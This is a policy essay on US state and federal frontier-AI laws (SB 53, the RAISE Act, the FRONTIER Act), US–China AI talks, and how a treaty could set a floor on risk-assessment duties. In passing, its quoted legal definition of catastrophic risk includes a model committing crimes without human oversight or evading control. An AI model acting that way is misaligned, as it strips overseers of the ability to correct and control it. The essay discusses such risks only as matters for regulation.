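California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to a state emergency office. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

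New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two laws as closely related. Almost every large American developer does business in California, so most of them already have the kind of legal duties a floor would contain.

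The federal government could try to rely on these laws to carry out a treaty. But it would be responsible to the other parties if California repealed its law, and it cannot order California to keep it. Negotiators could allow a reservation for federal states, as they did in the AI convention, but the other parties would have no assurance about the United States, the country that matters most.

### Attempts to override the states

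Federal action so far has mostly aimed to remove state duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" laws.

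In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal rules displace some state AI laws. The statement is not a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency can displace state law without one (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

A government can get its way through pressure when its legal powers are not enough. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent,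 but it died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. Its basic duties would apply to developers above the same computing threshold as California's, and larger companies would have to do more. Trahan's office describes one tier for companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and a top tier for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending.

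The bill's July version would have stopped states from imposing their own new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the bill. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

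The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so someone will have to introduce it again. Its chances are better in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

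Large developers would not necessarily oppose them. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure and outside auditing as measures that large developers and safety advocates both support (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But a company that asks for one national law may mainly want it to replace several state laws. A better test of what developers want is whether they would accept a federal floor that leaves stricter state laws in place, and an international floor would also leave stricter laws in place.

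The companies have also made a less demanding promise. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord therefore doesn't make up for the lack of a federal duty, though under wording like Article 16's a government could cite it as a measure it maintains.

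### The president's refusal

The premise about federal law is true, but the main obstacle has changed. In 2023 the administration wanted a treaty but was held back because Congress had not legislated. By late 2026 Congress was working on a law, but the administration opposed international rules. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

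Congress can override a president's veto, but it cannot negotiate or ratify a treaty for him. A federal statute would remove the legal difficulty that American negotiators cited in Strasbourg, but the president could still refuse to sign. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, concludes that no international instrument can bind a federal government that considers control over domestic AI development strategically essential. That is right about this administration, but the next president, who takes office in January 2029, could think differently.

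If governments opened talks on a floor now, the United States would probably stay away, which is different from the failure predicted in the pessimistic argument. The other governments would have to choose between waiting, writing a loose text in the hope of attracting a later US administration, and writing a firmer text without the United States.

### The talks between the United States and China

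The same administration has been willing to discuss AI risk with China. In September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official accounts, in which the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

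The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against having illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

Neither government has promised to require anything of its companies. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The two governments are therefore a long way from a treaty with numerical terms.

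The warning channel may still lead to one specific duty, compulsory incident reporting. A government can pass on only the incidents it hears about, and no general federal law requires American developers to report them to the federal government. California's reports go to a state office. If the administration wants the channel to work, it has a reason to want compulsory reporting, whatever it thinks of regulation. It would also have to agree with China on what counts as a serious incident, and a floor would need that sort of definition.

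### What differs from 2024

The convention was hard to make specific because it covers AI in so many fields, whereas a floor would apply to a handful of companies that do similar work. Negotiators can define those companies with figures for computing power, revenue and spending, as the FRONTIER Act does in a few lines.

The harms covered are narrower too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. California's definition is similar. Lawyers could argue about what counts as "material", but far less than about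 what counts as a risk to democracy.

The higher stakes make agreement harder. The convention did not threaten the income of any American company, but a duty to delay a model's release could make a developer lose its lead. Governments also see frontier models as military and intelligence assets, and would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect them or to publish what they can do. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study which argues that private control of data on models' capabilities, together with rivalry between states, prevents meaningful coordination until a crisis crosses borders.

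The small number of companies and the narrower harms make it easier to write an exact rule, but the stakes make governments less willing to accept a demanding one. A floor could easily be more precise than the convention and still require little that developers don't already do.

### One duty written at four levels

The duty to assess and reduce severe risks can serve as a test case because it appears in the convention and in every law on frontier developers. The table lists four ways to write it, from loosest to strictest.

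| Form of the duty | Possible wording | Nearest existing rule | Who could accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| General measures | Each state adopts or maintains measures to identify, prevent and mitigate severe risks | Article 16 of the convention | Nearly any government willing to sign |
| Company policy | Each state requires frontier developers by law to write and follow a policy on severe risks | EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act | The EU and South Korea |
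| Published framework | The policy must cover listed subjects, and the developer must publish it | California's SB 53 | The EU with small changes; the United States only after a federal law |
| Fixed thresholds | Above a set level of capability, no release until a licensed outside body approves the safeguards | None | No government |

Suppose that a developer finds, a week before release, that its model can help a chemistry student to make a nerve agent.

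**General measures.** The outcome depends on national law. One government that accepted this wording might have a statute that stops the release, while another might have the White House accord and a law against misleading consumers. Both could claim to comply, as the host state's example under the convention showed.

Almost any government could accept wording like this, because it could point to something it already does. The Trump administration could carry it out without Congress, but it would object to the treaty itself, so even the loosest text might not bring the United States in. China could also accept it, since it has required security assessments of many public AI services since 2023, though those rules mostly concern the content the services produce.

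**Company policy.** The treaty would require the developer to follow its own written policy. If the policy promises to hold back any model that helps people make chemical weapons, the developer can't release this model. If the policy says only that the company will weigh risks against benefits, the company can do that and still release the model. It could also change the policy during that week, unless the treaty forbade sudden changes.

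The EU AI Act already goes beyond this. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by having experts try to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission can judge whether they did enough and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have no equivalent statute and would need one. Canada and Japan would lose little by passing one, because they have no large domestic developer to protect.

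If the floor required a published framework, a developer would have to state in advance which capabilities count as dangerous and how it will decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Journalists, rivals and regulators could then compare its decision with its promise. The company would still choose its own thresholds, and it could set them too high.

The FRONTIER Act's list is a good draft for such a treaty, since most of it comes almost word for word from the law that California's developers already follow. A framework would have to cover:

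- the risk thresholds the developer uses, and how it tests whether a model crosses them
- how it decides whether to release a model, and whether to use it inside the company
- how it uses third parties to check its risk assessments and safeguards
- security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it
- how it finds and responds to serious incidents
- how it makes sure that staff follow the framework, and when it will revise it

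The bill would also require an outside auditor to check every year whether the developer followed its framework, which California does not do. The list includes internal use, so the bill would cover activity that the convention's research exemption leaves unregulated.

The EU would have to change less than it might seem. The AI Act does not list these elements, but its accompanying code of practice asks for most of them, and many large developers have signed it. However, the code is voluntary, and it asks companies to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps address the risks. The EU would need to make publication compulsory and reconcile its broad idea of systemic risk with the American list of catastrophes. Schwab and colleagues report a comparison that found no direct counterpart in EU law for California's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

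The definition of harm is likely to cause the most trouble at this level. Negotiators could adopt the narrower American definition as the minimum and let the EU keep its own, which would be easy to agree on but would give Europeans nothing new. Adopting the European definition would require the United States to regulate risks such as large-scale manipulation, which American legislators have so far left out of their frontier AI laws.

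With **fixed thresholds**, the treaty itself would limit how much help a model could give with a nerve agent, and the developer could not release the model until a licensed body confirmed that its safeguards worked. No law does this today. The numbers in the American statutes determine which companies are covered and how large a catastrophe must be to count, not how safe a model must be.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest. Top-tier developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation that is licensed by the Commerce Department and has access to unredacted records at any time. But the verifier would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree about that. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a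 final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work because the technology changes too fast. Fathom has an interest in promoting that idea, but its point is sound for tests of capability. Test results depend on how hard the testers try to extract dangerous answers, and if a threshold were tied to one test, developers would be tempted to train for that test. Some tests are also kept secret because a public list of questions about nerve agents would help people who want to make them.

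The argument is less convincing on matters that don't change quickly. A rule requiring an outside check before release, whatever method the checker uses, would not go out of date. If methods are left to competing verifiers, developers would choose among them and might prefer lenient ones. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and would revoke a verifier's licence when models it approved prove unsafe, but revocation comes after something has gone wrong. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, instead wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to Washington Examiner reporting relayed by the partisan newsletter amuse on X in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

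Verification would be harder under a treaty than under a national law, because each government would license the verifiers on its own territory. Americans would have to trust a body approved by the Chinese government, and vice versa. International inspectors would avoid this problem, but neither government has shown any sign of letting foreigners examine its best models. Higher stakes matter most for international inspection, which is out of reach for now.

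The published framework seems to be the most specific of the four versions that a serious negotiation could aim for. Its contents are already law for large American developers and are close to the EU's code. Before January 2029, negotiators would probably have to pursue it without the United States.

### Ways to keep the detail

Negotiators have several devices for protecting precise wording. Each of them costs something.

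Negotiators could start by writing down only duties that parties already have, which is largely how the cybercrime convention kept its detail. Incident-reporting deadlines show how this would work for AI. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. The EU's code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A floor requiring reports within 15 days would be specific and would leave each of these deadlines in place.

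A rule that copies existing law would change almost nothing where it applies, which makes it shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Its main value would be in stopping a later government from repealing the duty, which is useful given that the EU postponed its own rules in 2026. The rule would also copy the gaps in existing law. The comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite found that neither California nor the EU adds up related incidents that are individually too small to report, requires reports of near misses, or lets a regulator escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

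**An annex that members can update** keeps numbers out of the main text, so members can correct them without every government ratifying the change. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar domestically by letting the Commerce Department change the thresholds for coverage by regulation, but the July text only lets the department raise them. The department would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which allow developers to build a dangerous model with less computing power, but it couldn't respond by lowering the threshold. The EU's version is better because the Commission can adjust its computing threshold in either direction.

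Governments dislike accepting rules they have not seen yet, so the usual compromise is to let an update take effect unless enough members object. Under the main treaty on ship safety, a technical amendment passes unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. An AI annex on that model would probably let either the United States or China block any update, so it might soon be as outdated as a treaty with fixed numbers.

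**Later protocols** let negotiators start with general principles and add detail when governments trust one another more, but this can take many years. The tobacco treaty's protocol on smuggling came nine years after the main text and took another six to enter into force. A protocol to the AI convention cannot bind anyone before the convention itself is in force. It would also reach only states that can join the convention, and China would need an invitation from the Council of Europe's ministers to do so.

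The AI convention already requires each party to file a public declaration of how it will deal with companies, and Ukraine's shows how little one can contain. A floor could require each government to name the law it relies on, the authority that enforces it, the companies it covers and the penalty for a breach, and to give six months' notice of any change. This would take little effort, and governments would not have to agree on what the law should say. But a government with a very weak law could comply just by describing it in full. Fuller declarations would also embarrass some governments, which might then decline to join.

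Listing the required elements exactly would help with a problem that American legislators already face on a smaller scale. If a federal floor preserves state laws that are "more protective", somebody has to decide which laws those are. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents are easy to compare. It is harder to rank a law that requires an audit against one that requires publication instead. An international floor would raise the same question about every national law, and a more exact list would leave less room for argument.

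**A small founding group** could write stricter rules from the start. The EU and South Korea already have binding duties on assessing risk, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan might be persuaded to follow. Such a group could agree on the published framework fairly quickly, but it would contain few frontier developers. It would have to rely on access to its markets to influence American developers. Leicht thinks that enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is already politically fragile, and a few smaller countries would find it even harder.

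The United States and China could instead form a group of two, which would cover most frontier developers but leave other countries without a say in rules about risks they share. Countries outside Europe and North America have some experience of this, since Cameroon and Ghana joined the CAI as observers only in 2025, after the text of the AI convention was final.

The last device is to **make entry into force depend on ratification by the states that host developers**, much as the ozone treaty needed ratification by countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption. This reassures each host that its companies will not be bound while their rivals are free, which probably matters more to the United States and China than any softening of the text.

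Requiring ratification by named states also gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. A percentage threshold would not help much, because so many of the developers are in the United States that almost any demanding threshold would require its ratification.

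Negotiators could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents require little of developers, so those duties could take effect among the first few members. Duties that might delay a release would wait until both the United States and China had joined. In the meantime, developers in the founding states would lose little to their rivals, but it would be no harder for the student to get the nerve agent recipe.
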